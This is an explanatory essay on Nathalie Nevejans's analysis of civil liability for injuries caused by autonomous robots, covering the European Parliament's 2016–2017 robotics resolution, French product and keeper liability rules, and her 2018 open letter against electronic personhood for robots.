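# Nathalie Nevejans on liability for harm caused by autonomous robots

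## 2016: the European Parliament's draft rules for robots and Nevejans's study

Nathalie Nevejans is a French scholar of private law who works on the law and ethics of robotics. She teaches at the law faculty in Douai, part of the Université d'Artois in northern France. Autonomous robots are physical machines that sense their surroundings, decide and act without a human controlling each action. Her central position is that when such a robot injures someone, the people and companies behind it should pay, and that existing liability law can mostly ensure this with some adaptation. In 2018 she started an open letter against making the robot itself liable.

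When Nevejans first worked for the European Parliament, in 2016, she was a *maître de conférences*, roughly a tenured lecturer. By 2017 she also sat on the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research organisation. Her *Traité de droit et d'éthique de la robotique civile*, a 1,232-page treatise on the law and ethics of civil robotics, came out in January 2017. Université de Lille's *La responsabilité de l'IA* (2024), the programme of a conference in Lille, lists her as a professor and holder of the Responsible AI chair at Artois. France's national research agency funds the chair. Its stated purpose is to find ethical and legal ways to design and use AI responsibly, according to Université d'Artois' *Centre Droit Éthique et Procédures (CDEP)* (2026). She also supervised Alison Blondeau's *La responsabilité civile à l'épreuve des systèmes d'IA* (2026), a doctoral thesis on whether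 French law and the new EU rules still secure compensation for people harmed by AI systems.

### Who pays when a robot injures someone

In a 2017 article, *Comment protéger l'homme face aux robots ?*, Nevejans mentions a personal-assistance robot that cannot detect a child's hand under its wheels. Suppose such a robot crushes a visiting child's fingers in a family's living room.

Civil liability is the legal duty to compensate the child for that injury. A court can order compensation even if nobody has committed a crime. Under fault-based liability, the child's parents have to prove that somebody was careless, for example that the maker skipped a safety test or the owner ignored a warning light for a month. Under strict liability, they do not have to prove carelessness. A defendant who took every reasonable precaution still has to pay if the robot caused the injury and the parents can show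 whatever else the particular rule requires, such as a defect in the product.

Either way the parents need someone to sue, and only a person in the legal sense can owe money or be a defendant in court. Every human being is a person in this sense (a "natural" or "physical" person). So is a company, which lawyers call a legal person. It can own property, sign contracts and pay damages, although human beings have to act for it. In law a robot is a thing, not a person, so the parents must sue whoever made it, owned it or was using it.

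### The draft of 31 May 2016

On 20 January 2015, the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robotics and AI, mainly to draft civil law rules. The group also had members from the committees for industry, the internal market and employment. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU legislation, and Parliament can only request a proposal, so the group prepared a draft resolution addressed to the Commission. Mady Delvaux, the member responsible for the draft, presented it on 31 May 2016 as *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. Parliament adopted an amended text on 16 February 2017.

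Delvaux was worried about robots that learn. If a household robot injures a child's hand because the factory fitted a faulty sensor, the injury can be traced to the maker. But a robot might leave the factory in good order and, over six months of adapting to the household, develop a habit of passing close to the rug where children play, without anyone having programmed the habit or meant to teach it. Delvaux argued that existing rules work when the harm can be traced to a particular human who could have foreseen and avoided it. A robot that learns from its own varied experience would behave in ways no one could foresee, and the rules would then fail to identify who owes compensation. She concluded that the law needed new rules on how a machine can itself be responsible, partly or entirely, for what it does.

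The argument does not fully support the conclusion, because whether someone could have foreseen the harm matters a great deal when the victim has to prove fault, but much less under strict liability. Delvaux conceded in the same passage that manufacturers, owners or users could be strictly liable if the law classed the robot as a dangerous object, or if it fell under the rules on defective products. So the victim may still have someone to sue even when a human error cannot be traced.

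The draft recommended strict liability as the general rule. It also listed options for the Commission to study. One was compulsory insurance for producers or owners. Another was a compensation fund, either one general fund or a separate fund for each category of robot. Those who paid into a fund could have limited liability, and a register could link each robot to its fund. The most sophisticated robots could have the status of "electronic persons", with a duty to make good the damage they cause.

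### Whom Nevejans would hold liable

The Legal Affairs Committee commissioned Nevejans to assess the draft from a legal and ethical point of view. She finished *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* in October 2016. She rejected electronic personhood and then considered which human or company should pay for harm caused by a robot.

Nevejans began by arguing that lawmakers should ban the expression "robots' liability" because it implies that the robot might owe the compensation. The English version of her study replaces it with "vicarious liability for the robot(s)". This is an unfortunate choice, because in English law vicarious liability means answering for another person's wrong, as an employer does when a delivery driver runs someone over. Applied to a robot, the term implies that the machine committed the wrong and a human must answer for it, which is close to the idea she wanted to remove.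 The French original, *Règles européennes de droit civil en robotique* (2016), uses "responsabilité du fait des/du robot(s)", meaning liability for harm that robots cause. A French lawyer will connect this with *responsabilité du fait des choses*, the rule that whoever has a thing in their care compensates the harm it does, so the French term still treats the robot as a thing.

The English version distorts a second sentence in the same way. In the French text, Nevejans writes that only man ("seul l'homme") should be held liable, with the support of insurance. She was contrasting humans with machines, and in that contrast companies belong with humans. The English has "only a physical person should be held liable, through various insurance mechanisms". Read literally, that would exempt every company, including nearly all robot manufacturers, though she names producers among the liable parties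 on the next page.

Nevejans thought many accidents would be ordinary ones. If a defect in the machine caused the harm, the EU's 1985 product liability directive could apply. Delvaux had described the directive as covering only manufacturing defects, but Nevejans also included a producer's failure to warn customers of dangers and a deficient safety system as possible defects. On this broader reading, some of the harm from robots' new abilities would also result from a defect, and she thought this partly answered the concern raised in the draft. If the user had made a mistake, strict or fault-based liability would apply, depending on the circumstances. She agreed, though, that the cause of an accident may be harder to find when the robot can teach itself new things.

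Nevejans called the proposal to make strict liability the general rule "very interesting". The victim would have to prove only the damage and the causal link between the robot's behaviour and that damage, not that someone was careless. But the victim would still have to work out whom to sue, which Nevejans expected to remain difficult. She therefore considered, case by case, who might be liable for accidents that do not meet the conditions of the 1985 directive.

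Some robots come with open-source software so that buyers can write their own applications. If such an application causes the robot to do damage, the person who programmed it should in principle be liable. If the harm stems from design or production, such as an error in an algorithm, the designer or producer should pay. Nevejans noted that the type of liability may then differ between a victim who bought the robot, who has a claim under the contract, and an outsider such as the visiting child, whose claim falls outside it. She suggested that EU legislators consider dropping this distinction, as the 1985 directive already does.

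When the damage arises from use, or while the robot is still learning, Nevejans would hold its user or owner liable. The outcome could again depend on who is involved. If a professional user trains a robot badly and it injures a third party, the future EU instrument could govern the claim. If the same training injures an employee who works with the robot, the case is an accident at work, which is covered by separate legal rules.

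In her last case, a company (the lessor) hires out a self-learning robot to a series of shops, to demonstrate products or carry advertising. Each shop teaches the robot something, so if it later hurts a customer, it may be impossible to tell which shop's teaching caused the harm. Nevejans proposed that the lessor should remain liable unless the evidence points elsewhere.

The lessor rule is the only presumption on her list. The other assignments of liability depend on knowing whether the harm began in an application, the design or use, which a robot's learning can obscure. In the living-room case, the producer will blame the family for what the robot learned at home, and the family will blame the producer for building a robot that could learn it. Her list gives a judge no way to choose between them. In 2016 she could have extended the lessor rule by presuming the producer or the owner liable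 until they proved otherwise, but she did not.

Under Delvaux's draft, once the responsible parties were known, their liability would depend on the instructions the robot had received and its degree of autonomy. A robot's "teacher" would be more liable the longer its "education" had lasted, while the other parties would be less liable the more autonomous the robot was or the better it could learn. Nevejans found ideas worth exploring here, but asked for a rule that was more precise and simpler to apply, since judges with little knowledge of the technology might struggle with the subtleties. Her response was mild, given that the formula has a serious gap. If the humans' share of liability shrinks as autonomy grows, and the robot cannot owe anything, the injured child bears part of the loss unless a fund or an insurer covers it.

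Parliament changed the formula before adopting the resolution. The new wording appears in slides that Nevejans presented in July 2017, *Les problèmes juridiques posés par la robotique et l'IA*. Under it, the trainer's responsibility increases with the robot's autonomy, its capacity to learn and the length of its training. The reversal fits her general position far better than the draft did, although the trainer may be hard to identify when a robot has learned from everyone it interacted with.

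Nevejans fully supported one of the draft's recommendations, which stated that, except in cases of damage to property, the law should not restrict the damages a victim can recover merely because a non-human agent caused the harm.

### One regime for all robots

Delvaux's recommendations concerned "smart autonomous robots", and Nevejans foresaw a practical problem with giving these their own liability regime while other robots stayed under the traditional rules. After an accident, one side might do better under the special regime and the other under the ordinary law, so they would dispute which kind of robot it was. Before considering the injury, the judge would need an expert's help to compare the machine's characteristics with the legal definition. Nearly every lawsuit over a robot might thus begin with a technical report on what the machine can do, which would make proceedings slower and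 considerably more expensive. She suggested applying the new provisions to all robots, even though only the autonomous ones make it really difficult to work out who is liable.

Her remarks on definitions elsewhere in the study make the danger plausible. She did not count the da Vinci surgical robot as autonomous, because surgeons operate it remotely, and she thought most drones would not easily qualify either, since a pilot steers them from the ground. But researchers were already developing autonomous drones. Experts could spend a long time deciding whether a drone that flies itself for part of a journey and is steered by a pilot for the rest counts as autonomous.

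Nevejans's proposal for a single regime covering all robots would probably spare the courts many disputes about classification, though not all. Courts would no longer have to distinguish autonomous robots from other robots, but they would still have to decide which machines count as robots, and Nevejans acknowledged that scientists have no real consensus on what a robot is. She also noted that many autonomous robots will move about, some of them carrying goods or people, and asked legislators to settle how the new rules would fit with those on vehicle approval and road accidents.

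It also fits poorly with what she had told French parliamentarians ten months earlier. At a hearing on 10 December 2015, whose transcript the Sénat publishes, she called a common regime for robots impossible because different robots needed different legal regimes. Her example was the marketing of an industrial robot compared with a surgical one. But one can want separate safety rules for those two machines and the same liability rule when either of them injures somebody. She did not draw that distinction at the hearing, and in the study she did not mention having changed her mind.

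Nevejans became less confident in existing law between 2015 and 2016. At the 2015 hearing she saw no real legal void, apart from isolated gaps such as self-driving vehicles, and trusted the courts to adapt the law to autonomous robots by loosening some of its concepts. In the 2016 study she wrote that many areas of law, such as copyright, were coping well and needed only adjustments. But she thought "whole chapters" of civil liability might need rethinking where a machine causes damage that no one can easily trace to a human error. The French text is clearer than the English about which chapters she meant: the legal grounds of liability, the attribution of damage, and its social weight. Her concern was close to the fear that had moved Delvaux, though Nevejans would never have accepted making the robot itself liable.

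By 2017 Nevejans had regained most of her confidence in existing liability law. In her article that year, she dismissed the argument that the law leaves people unprotected against dangerous robots, and began from the rules already in the French civil code. She still raised the question of rethinking liability for autonomous robots, but as a heading with a question mark. In the slides of July 2017, she said more bluntly that liability law still suits robotics, but "un peu moins" (a little less) when the robot is autonomous.

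## 2017: how existing law would assign liability

In her 2017 article *Comment protéger l'homme face aux robots ?*, Nevejans started from two strict liability rules in the French civil code. Under product liability, the producer is liable if a robot injures someone because it is unsafe. If the robot has no safety defect and the harm comes from its use, the user is liable under the rule on things in one's care. She then asked how liability would be divided if nobody was controlling the robot when it did harm.

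### Suing the producer

France wrote the 1985 product liability directive into its civil code in 1998. A victim can sue the producer without having a contract with it. Nevejans took "product" to cover both hardware and software, so a bug in the navigation code counts as a defect just as a cracked wheel does. If the flaw is in a component, such as a bought-in sensor, the component's maker can be liable together with the robot's maker. Whoever sold or rented out the robot is liable only if the producer can't be identified. The victim can sue for ten years after the producer puts the robot into circulation.

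The victim has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Nevejans expected the defect to be the hardest to prove. Under the code, a product is defective when it does not offer the safety people can legitimately expect, and the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, has held that a dangerous product is not necessarily defective. The victim therefore has to show an anomaly or failure in the robot, or an abnormal degree of danger. One of her examples is a home robot that perceives its surroundings too poorly to move safely.

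A missing warning can also make a robot defective, and Nevejans thought warnings would become central in robotics. For example, the producer of an assistance robot that cannot detect a child's hand under its wheels would have to warn buyers about this. Consumers need very full information, more than professionals who can recognise certain risks. A clear warning may also help the producer argue that the robot was not defective, although a visiting child would not have read it.

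A producer can still be held liable even if it followed every technical standard. The development-risk defence is more useful to it than compliance with standards. Under this defence, the producer escapes liability if it proves that, when it put the robot into circulation, scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to detect the defect.

### Suing the keeper

Where there is no safety defect, Nevejans turned to the rule on things in one's care, in article 1242 of the civil code. The leading case is *Jand'heur*, decided by the Cour de cassation in 1930 after a lorry knocked down a girl. The court held that the keeper of a thing cannot escape liability by proving that he was not at fault. The thing need not have an internal flaw, and it does not matter whether a person was operating it. Nevejans concluded that, on this point, a court need not ask whether a robot was autonomous.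 French courts have since applied the rule to escalators, lifts, automatic shop doors and a sofa.

The victim must show that the thing was the instrument of the damage, at least in part. If the thing touched the victim, courts presume that it played an active role. The keeper can still plead the victim's fault or *force majeure*, meaning an outside event that the keeper could neither foresee nor resist.

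Courts presume that the owner is the keeper unless he proves that custody had passed to someone else, such as a person hiring the robot. To decide who had custody, they look for actual power to use, direct and control the thing. The owner of a household robot clearly uses it, but it is harder to say that he directs and controls it when it chooses its own route and acts on behaviour it has learned by itself.

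Pouget's French doctoral thesis, *La réparation du dommage impliquant une intelligence artificielle* (2019), traces the test to a 1941 ruling. A thief had taken a doctor's car and run someone down, and the court held that the doctor was no longer the keeper. But the thief had control in his place. When an owner loses control of an autonomous robot, nobody else takes over, so a court applying the test literally might find that the robot had no keeper.

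### Keeping the user liable after control is lost

Nevejans offered three ways round this. The first is an analogy with thrown objects. French lawyers can regard someone who throws a thing as its keeper while it is in the air, because he chose its path in advance. Similarly, a user who gives a robot a task for his own purposes would remain its keeper while it carries out the task. Courts could adopt this reading without a new statute. The comparison is loose, though, because an autonomous robot works out its own path, so its user chooses the goal but much less of what happens on the way.

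Her second model is article 1243, which makes the owner of an animal, or the person using it, liable for the harm it does, even if it has strayed or escaped. Courts accept that losing control of an animal does not end custody of it. A robot out of control would be like a runaway horse. This is the closer comparison because an animal also moves of its own accord, but the article covers only animals, so the legislature would have to extend or copy it.

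Two Swiss lawyers, Sylvain Métille and Nicolas Guyot, had already questioned the animal comparison in plaidoyer's *Le moment est venu de reconnaître un statut juridique aux robots* (2015). They argued that an animal's keeper is liable because the animal is a danger he must control, whereas people buy robots precisely so that the robots can act alone. The objection has more force in Switzerland, where a keeper can avoid liability by proving that he supervised the animal properly. It would be odd to apply that test to a machine meant to work without supervision. Nevejans needed only the French rule that an animal's escape does not end liability, however well the animal was supervised.

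The comparison with animals can also make someone other than the user liable. Vermeys (2018), in *La responsabilité civile du fait des agents autonomes*, proposed replacing "animal" with "algorithm" in Quebec's article on animals. Someone who buys an Amazon Echo owns the speaker, but Amazon designed and still owns Alexa, the software that runs on it, so Amazon would be liable for the harm Alexa causes. Nevejans concluded that the user would be liable because she compared the whole robot to the animal, not just its software.

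Nevejans's third suggestion was to copy France's compensation system for road accidents, but she thought this far more cumbersome than the other two and unjustified for many autonomous robots.

### Whether the keeper test survives autonomy

Vermeys doubted that the ordinary keeper test would work for autonomous robots. He drew on the French jurist Jean Carbonnier, who thought a keeper must be able to master every element of the thing, perhaps including its inner secrets. A user does not know the robot's code and often cannot get access to it. The programmer can hardly master the robot either, because a system that learns from new data gradually moves beyond what he wrote. The problem is worse in Quebec, where a keeper can escape liability by proving that he was not at fault, and no court would expect a reasonable householder to master a neural network. A French keeper has no such defence,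 so in French law the objection concerns only whether the user is a keeper.

Pouget thought he is, provided courts read the test broadly. Directing a robot would include teaching it or giving it instructions. Controlling it would mean having to manage and prevent the risks it creates, and usually being able to switch it off. Using it would mean benefiting from what it does. He saw no need for the comparison with animals if the test was read this way.

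The generous reading is open to an objection that Pouget himself reports. It comes from Alexandra Mendoza-Caminade, who co-supervised his thesis and had written about robots that assist dependent people. The better such a robot adapts to its user's weaknesses, the less sense it makes to call the user its keeper, and one might more plausibly say that the robot is looking after the user. Pouget replied that civil liability exists to compensate victims and that being dependent does not exempt anyone from it. That is a good reason for wanting someone to pay, but a weaker reason for saying that a bedridden user controls the robot that lifts him. Nevejans had described custody as real power over the thing, whereas Pouget's version of control comes close to a duty that judges assign to whoever they think should bear the risk.

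French judges could well take that step, since they took a bolder one in *Jand'heur*. Albaric and Juncker (2022), in *Robotics law*, shared Nevejans's confidence and thought French liability rules seemed adequate for robots, at least until true intelligences emerge. Lacroix (2021), in *Portrait-robot de la responsabilité du robot*, was more cautious about Quebec. She saw no legal vacuum there but found no provision that gives a certain answer.

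### The robot mower

Parliament's 2017 resolution repeated Delvaux's argument that existing law would not be enough for robots whose learning makes them partly unpredictable. Nevejans thought this argument was exaggerated. She argued that a robot that teaches itself may do things no human told it to do, but people can still foresee them. Her example is a robot mower that leaves its working area and injures a child. This behaviour is abnormal, and neither the producer nor the owner wanted it, but it is predictable because anyone can imagine a self-driving mower crossing the edge of a lawn.

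Nevejans did not apply the two rules to the mower, but they can be applied to it as she describes them. Suppose the child lives next door and was playing on her parents' side of the boundary.

To hold the owner liable, the parents have to prove the injury and the mower's part in it. Since the mower struck the child, a court would presume that it played an active role and that the owner was its keeper. He could try to prove that a gardening firm had taken over the mower that week, or that the child was at fault. *Force majeure* looks hopeless if the escape was foreseeable. Showing that he had read the manual and set the boundary correctly would not help him. His best argument is that he lost control once the mower left the lawn, but the comparison with a thrown object counters this, because he set the mower to mow.

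Métais (2024), in *Vers une responsabilité civile « présumée » ?*, warned that this route may be harder than it looks, because courts require the thing to have been abnormal, which is difficult to show of a complex algorithm. That worry seems misplaced for the mower because, according to Pouget, the victim has to prove abnormality when the thing was motionless, but courts presume causation when it was moving.

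The parents must prove much more against the producer. Spinning blades are dangerous, but danger alone does not make a product defective. A mower that leaves its set area probably does lack the safety people expect, but the producer may reply that the owner set the boundary badly. The parents must also prove that the defect caused the injury, without a presumption of causation. They will probably need an expert, and data from the mower that perhaps only the producer can read.

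The producer could then raise the development-risk defence. Nevejans's premise that any buyer could imagine a mower escaping weakens this defence, because the producer could hardly claim not to have known of the risk. The producer might still argue that it knew mowers could escape but had no means of detecting the particular fault that caused this escape.

The parents' easier claim is therefore against the owner, who may have done nothing except switch the mower on. Nevejans was uneasy about such results. She suggested that stronger obligations on the producer might replace the user's liability where he had merely used his robot, but she did not say whether this would cover the mower's owner. If it did, the parents would lose their easier claim and would have to prove that the mower was defective.

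### Unpredictability as a defect

Nevejans defined real unpredictability as behaviour that people cannot conceive of, as distinct from behaviour that is dangerous but conceivable. She thought the EU's 2006 directive on machinery already banned selling a robot capable of this, since nobody could guard against the risks. If a producer sold one anyway and it was unpredictable enough to be dangerous, she would treat it as defective and make the producer pay.

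Her reason was the principle French lawyers call *risque-profit*, that whoever profits from an activity should bear the cost of the harm it does. The user has no technical means of preventing an unpredictable robot's actions. Making him pay would also leave the producer indifferent to the risk, whereas a producer who expects to pay will try to contain it before the robot leaves the factory. She did not accept that making producers liable would hold back innovation. She thought a series of accidents would do far more damage to the industry, especially to service robots, and that buyers would have more confidence in machines that the law forced producers to make safe.

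Nevejans allowed one possible exception, for an unpredictable robot that brings people benefits no other technology can match, provided that someone weighs those benefits against the risks to society. A rescue robot that reaches people nothing else can reach might be an example. She did not say who would weigh the benefits and risks, or who would compensate a person the robot injured. If the exception means that the robot is not defective, the loss falls on its user or the victim, which is the outcome she had just argued against.

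The development-risk defence is a more serious difficulty. Nevejans described it earlier in the article but did not return to it when she discussed unpredictable robots, where it matters most. If nobody could have conceived of what the robot did, the producer can argue that nobody could have detected the defect either. Vermeys thought Quebec's equivalent defence was especially troublesome for victims because deep learning was so new. Métais noted that the defence depends on what anyone could have detected when the product went into circulation, while an AI system may develop unforeseen behaviour afterwards.

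Nevejans could reply that the outcome depends on what the defect is. The defence may well succeed if the defect is the particular thing the robot did, but it fails if the defect is that the producer sold a learning robot without firm limits on what it could come to do, because the producer could have known that on the day of sale. Her argument needs the second description, which also fits her slides of July 2017, where she called unpredictability a design defect and insisted that humans must always be able to control their robots, even autonomous ones. A court might accept this description, but nothing in the article requires it to.

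Even then, the victim would have to prove that the robot lacked such limits. Vermeys gives the example of a self-driving car that fails to stop at a junction. The brakes may have failed, the programmer may have left out the stop function, the training data may have included no similar junction, or a prankster may have put a film over the stop sign. When even the programmer cannot explain the decision, it may be impossible to separate his responsibility from that of the people who trained the system or supplied the data. Métille and Guyot add that a producer can try to show that the defect arose after the sale. French courts presume that the defect was there from the start, so the producer would have to prove otherwise, but it would have many later events to point to if the robot had spent two years learning in someone's house.

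### Training, and who blames whom

Nevejans also favoured treating unpredictability as a defect because it removed the need to share out liability according to how long the user had trained the robot. In 2016 she had found ideas worth exploring in that proposal, but by 2017 she was calling the calculation impossible, even in the version Parliament adopted. Under the same paragraph of the resolution, courts should not confuse skills the robot gained from training with those that depend strictly on its ability to learn by itself. A judge would have to decide how much of a robot's habit of cutting corners came from the family's instructions and how much it picked up alone, and could not work this out from the number of months it had spent in the house.

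Even if the formula is dropped, the parties can still argue about training. The mower's owner will say that the machine was defective, and the producer will say that the owner taught it badly or set it up wrongly. An older French idea might have helped the victim. In the 1950s the Cour de cassation began to separate custody of a thing's structure from custody of its behaviour, so that a manufacturer could remain the keeper of what was inside a gas cylinder after handing it over. Métais mentions a proposal to revive this distinction for AI, with the hardware maker and the software developer each liable for a part. Nevejans thought that a 2002 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on the 1985 directive had ruled out this approach. If she is right, a victim can hold the producer liable without proving fault only by proving a defect.

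In her July 2017 slides, Nevejans warned against piling up potential defendants. She also concluded that liability law suits autonomous robots only "a little less" well than other robots. That is fair for the mower, since the child can probably recover from the owner, but it understates the problem for a robot that has really escaped its owner's control. In that case, a court might find that the owner was no longer the keeper and that the parents had not proved a defect, and the child would get nothing.

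In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a later study for the same parliamentary committee, Bertolini (2020) proposed avoiding this by making the party best able to control and manage the risk strictly liable, which would give the victim a single defendant to sue. Nevejans had already given good reasons for choosing the producer, but she applied them only to robots that, by her own account, were too unpredictable to be sold.

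## 2017 and 2018: the case against electronic personhood

In its resolution of February 2017, the European Parliament (2017) raised one more possible defendant, the robot itself. In paragraph 59, it asked the Commission to explore "all possible legal solutions" to the liability problem and gave six examples. Five concerned insurance and compensation funds. The sixth, point (f), was to give robots a legal status of their own eventually. Under it, the most advanced autonomous robots, if not others, would become "electronic persons" and would have to pay for the damage they did. The status might also cover robots that make autonomous decisions or deal independently with other people.

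In paragraph 59, Parliament asked only for a study, and in paragraph 56 it noted that, at least for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. Parliament had also toned down Delvaux's draft, which referred to electronic persons with "specific rights and obligations". The adopted text mentions only the obligation to pay and adds "in the long run". The French text is slightly stronger than the English, because it has "personnalité juridique" (legal personality) instead of "legal status".

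### A machine without a will

Nevejans made most of her objections in the 2016 study, so she was responding to the draft. She began with the reasons for making anything a legal person. One is likeness to human beings, which people cite when they argue for the legal personality of animals, since some animals are conscious and can suffer. Delvaux had not claimed that robots were conscious, and wanted the status for the practical purpose of making them liable.

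The other reason is to let something that is not human take part in legal life, as a company does. Nevejans denied that companies are a precedent for robots, because a company can act in law only through the human beings who represent it. She argued that if a human represents the robot in the same way, the electronic person is a fiction and the elaborate legal mechanism serves no purpose. If no human does, the robot has to act in law by itself, which a machine without consciousness, feelings or a will of its own cannot do. She could not see this changing within the 10 to 15 years covered by the draft.

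The first half of the dilemma is weaker. Every company acts through human beings, but companies still serve a purpose because their money is separate from that of the people behind them. If a delivery firm owes €1 million and has only €200,000, its creditors normally cannot make the shareholders pay the rest. An electronic person with a human representative could likewise hold money for victims to claim, so creating one would have an effect, even if it might be a bad idea.

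Nevejans's better reason for calling the status unnecessary was that insurance, perhaps combined with a fund, would compensate victims far more effectively. The ROSE project (2016), a Finnish research project on robots in welfare services, had made a similar point a month earlier. Legislators could introduce strict liability, compulsory insurance, funds and registration numbers without creating a category of electronic persons.

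Nevejans also argued that if robots had duties, they would have rights. Delvaux's draft linked the two, and she asked which rights robots would get. She questioned whether a robot in a hostile environment could refuse to cross a dangerous zone, whether a farm robot could demand leave, and whether a care robot could demand a salary before looking after an elderly person. She argued that nobody would build or buy robots with such rights.

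These examples prove less than she wanted, because legislators can choose which rights come with legal personality. A company can own property and go to court, but it cannot retire. A robot that owed compensation might need little more than the ability to hold money and be sued. In her 2017 article, Nevejans replied that even limited rights for a mere tool might sooner or later break down the boundary between humans and machines. She gave no evidence for this, but the history of companies lends it some support, since the European Convention on Human Rights now protects their property as well as that of human beings.

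Nevejans could imagine granting legal personality to a robot that asked for it in order to exercise rights in its own interest, and that showed something like consciousness or love. But outside science fiction, she wrote, robots were machines that people could throw away without concern for them.

### Relieving the producer

In the 2017 article, Nevejans also asked what anyone would gain by making the robot liable, apart from relieving manufacturers of liability. She argued that the buyer of an autonomous robot would have to insure it, as parents insure their children, and the manufacturer would no longer have to. The arrangement would therefore do nothing to make users or bystanders safer.

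Nevejans had not argued that personhood would shield producers in the liability chapter of the 2016 study. She had objected there that the status was useless, legally incoherent and degrading to humanity. The new argument fits her reasons for treating unpredictability as a defect, since in both cases she wanted producers to have a motive for preventing accidents.

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, opposed robot personality on the same ground in its opinion *Artificial Intelligence* (31 May 2017). The opinion's main author, Catelijne Muller of the committee's Workers' Group, wanted "machines [to] remain machines" under human control, according to the EESC's press release on the opinion. The committee objected to the moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the cost. It argued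 that liability law would lose its preventive effect once the risk of liability had passed from the manufacturer to the robot.

Nevejans quoted the passage in her July 2017 slides, where she also asked whether the purpose of robot personality was to free the manufacturer or designer of responsibility. The EESC (2019) restated its position and saw moral hazard in the use of AI as well as its development. This addition is sensible because an owner may also take less care if the robot pays.

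The committee rejected the comparison with companies because, it said, a natural person is always ultimately responsible for a company. This is wrong about who pays, since neither the directors who run a company nor its shareholders normally owe its debts. The committee could have argued instead that limited liability already leaves some victims without compensation and that the law should not create more such cases.

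Nevejans's version also has a gap. She assumed that the owner would insure the robot, but paragraph 59(a) left open whether producers or owners would have to take out the insurance. Parliament even suggested basing the scheme on a duty of producers to insure their robots in the annex to the resolution. Her fear was reasonable if the Commission combined personhood with insurance paid for by owners, but Parliament had not asked for that combination.

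### The open letter

In early 2018 the Commission was drafting its first communication on AI and robotics, and Nevejans feared that it would include legal personality for robots. In *AI and Robotics*, a call for signatures, Nevejans (2018) said she had written an open letter, modelled on one by Elon Musk, "to fight against this drift". More than 100 people had already signed it.

The letter is dated 5 April 2018 and had 156 signatories in early reports. They included Sanja Dogramadzi of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, according to TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018), and the robotics professor Noel Sharkey, whom Gizmodo Australia named alongside Nevejans. The count had reached 162 by 13 April. On 8 June, RENFORCE Blog (2018), a law blog at Utrecht University, reported 257 signatories within the EU.

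UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, published when the letter had 220 signatories, reproduces it in full. The signatories wanted European rules for robotics that focused on protecting users and third parties. They objected to paragraph 59(f) because they thought it relied on the false claim that nobody could prove liability for damage by autonomous, self-learning robots. They thought this claim overestimated the abilities of even the most advanced robots, and that science fiction and sensational press releases had probably influenced it.

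They then considered three legal models for an electronic person and rejected each:

- **A natural person.** The robot would have human rights, such as dignity, pay and citizenship, which would contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights.
- **A legal person, such as a company.** This model requires human beings who represent and direct the entity, and a robot has none.
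- **A trust**, in which a trustee manages property for someone else's benefit. The signatories considered trusts too complex, and a human trustee would still be responsible in the end. Nor would a trust settle who is liable.

Parliament had not proposed giving robots the status of natural persons, so the first objection does not apply to paragraph 59(f). The second and third largely repeat Nevejans's dilemma of 2016, since the signatories reject the company model because there would be no human behind the robot, and the trust model partly because there would be one. But legislators could require every robot to have a human representative, and the signatories gave no reason why that would be impossible. Their most useful point is that a trust would not settle liability, because it can hold money for victims but somebody still has to decide who pays when that money runs out.

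The letter does not mention that personhood might relieve producers of responsibility, but press coverage raised the idea. According to a news report that Loop Nauru reposted in April 2018, the experts warned that manufacturers, programmers and owners could claim they were not responsible for their robots. Gizmodo Australia asked whether the status would absolve robot makers in the same way a company protects its owners. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* described the proposal as shifting responsibility from the owner or manufacturer to the robot.

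Most of the attention, however, went to rights, so the public argued about the weaker part of Nevejans's case. Cuddy (2018), in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, reported for Euronews that the experts considered the plans "nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and a possible breach of human rights.

### Delvaux's reply and the French supporters

Agence Europe's *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* reports that Delvaux answered in a press release on 13 April. She insisted that Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to study the implications of a legal status. She complained that the experts had read only part of her report, which surprised her all the more because she understood that some of them had contributed to the work behind it. Nevejans, who wrote the committee's own study,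 would fit that description.

Delvaux was right about the wording. The signatories called paragraph 59(f) a recommendation and quoted it without the opening words, in which Parliament asks the Commission to explore and consider various solutions. Nevejans's call for signatures has the same fault. But she had already answered the "one option among others" defence in her 2017 article by pointing to the recitals, the statements of reasons at the start of the resolution. Parliament declared in one recital that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it can count as a simple tool in other people's hands, and raised in another the possible need for a new legal category. Nevejans concluded that the idea of personality ran through the whole text. That goes too far, given paragraph 56, but the recitals do make personhood look like the eventual outcome.

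Delvaux added that she personally preferred a risk-based approach, under which the person best placed to prevent the risk would be responsible. For a badly designed robot, that person will usually be the producer. She and Nevejans therefore disagreed less about who should pay today than their exchange suggests.

The best-known French supporter of personhood was Alain Bensoussan, a Paris lawyer who had proposed a "robot person" with an identity number, a legal representative and capital of its own. His proposal avoids much of Nevejans's dilemma, because a human or a company would act for the robot, so the machine would need no will, and the capital would give the status a purpose. To answer the charge that personhood shields producers, supporters can also propose that the producer supply the capital. They could cite paragraph 59 of the resolution, which mentions contributions from manufacturers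 to a fund, possibly as a one-off fee when the robot goes on the market.

### A robot with €30,000

To test the shielding claim, suppose a household robot injures a visiting child, causing €100,000 in harm. The robot is an electronic person and holds €30,000. The child's parents can prove a defect, so the producer would owe the full amount under ordinary product liability. The parents collect the robot's money first.

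| Rule | Who supplied the €30,000 | Child receives | Producer bears | Owner bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No electronic person | – | €100,000 | €100,000 | €0 |
| Robot's liability replaces the producer's | Owner | €30,000 | €0 | €30,000 |
| Robot's liability replaces the producer's | Producer | €30,000 | €30,000 | €0 |
| Robot's liability adds to the producer's | Owner | €100,000 | €70,000 | €30,000 |
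| Robot's liability adds to the producer's | Producer | €100,000 | €100,000 | €0 |

The second row shows the outcome Nevejans warned about. The producer pays nothing, the owner loses €30,000 and the child is left €70,000 short. If the producer supplied the €30,000, it still saves €70,000 at the child's expense. If the robot's liability is added to the producer's, the child receives full compensation, and the producer gains only if the owner's money covers part of it. The producer loses that gain if the law lets the owner reclaim the €30,000 from it.

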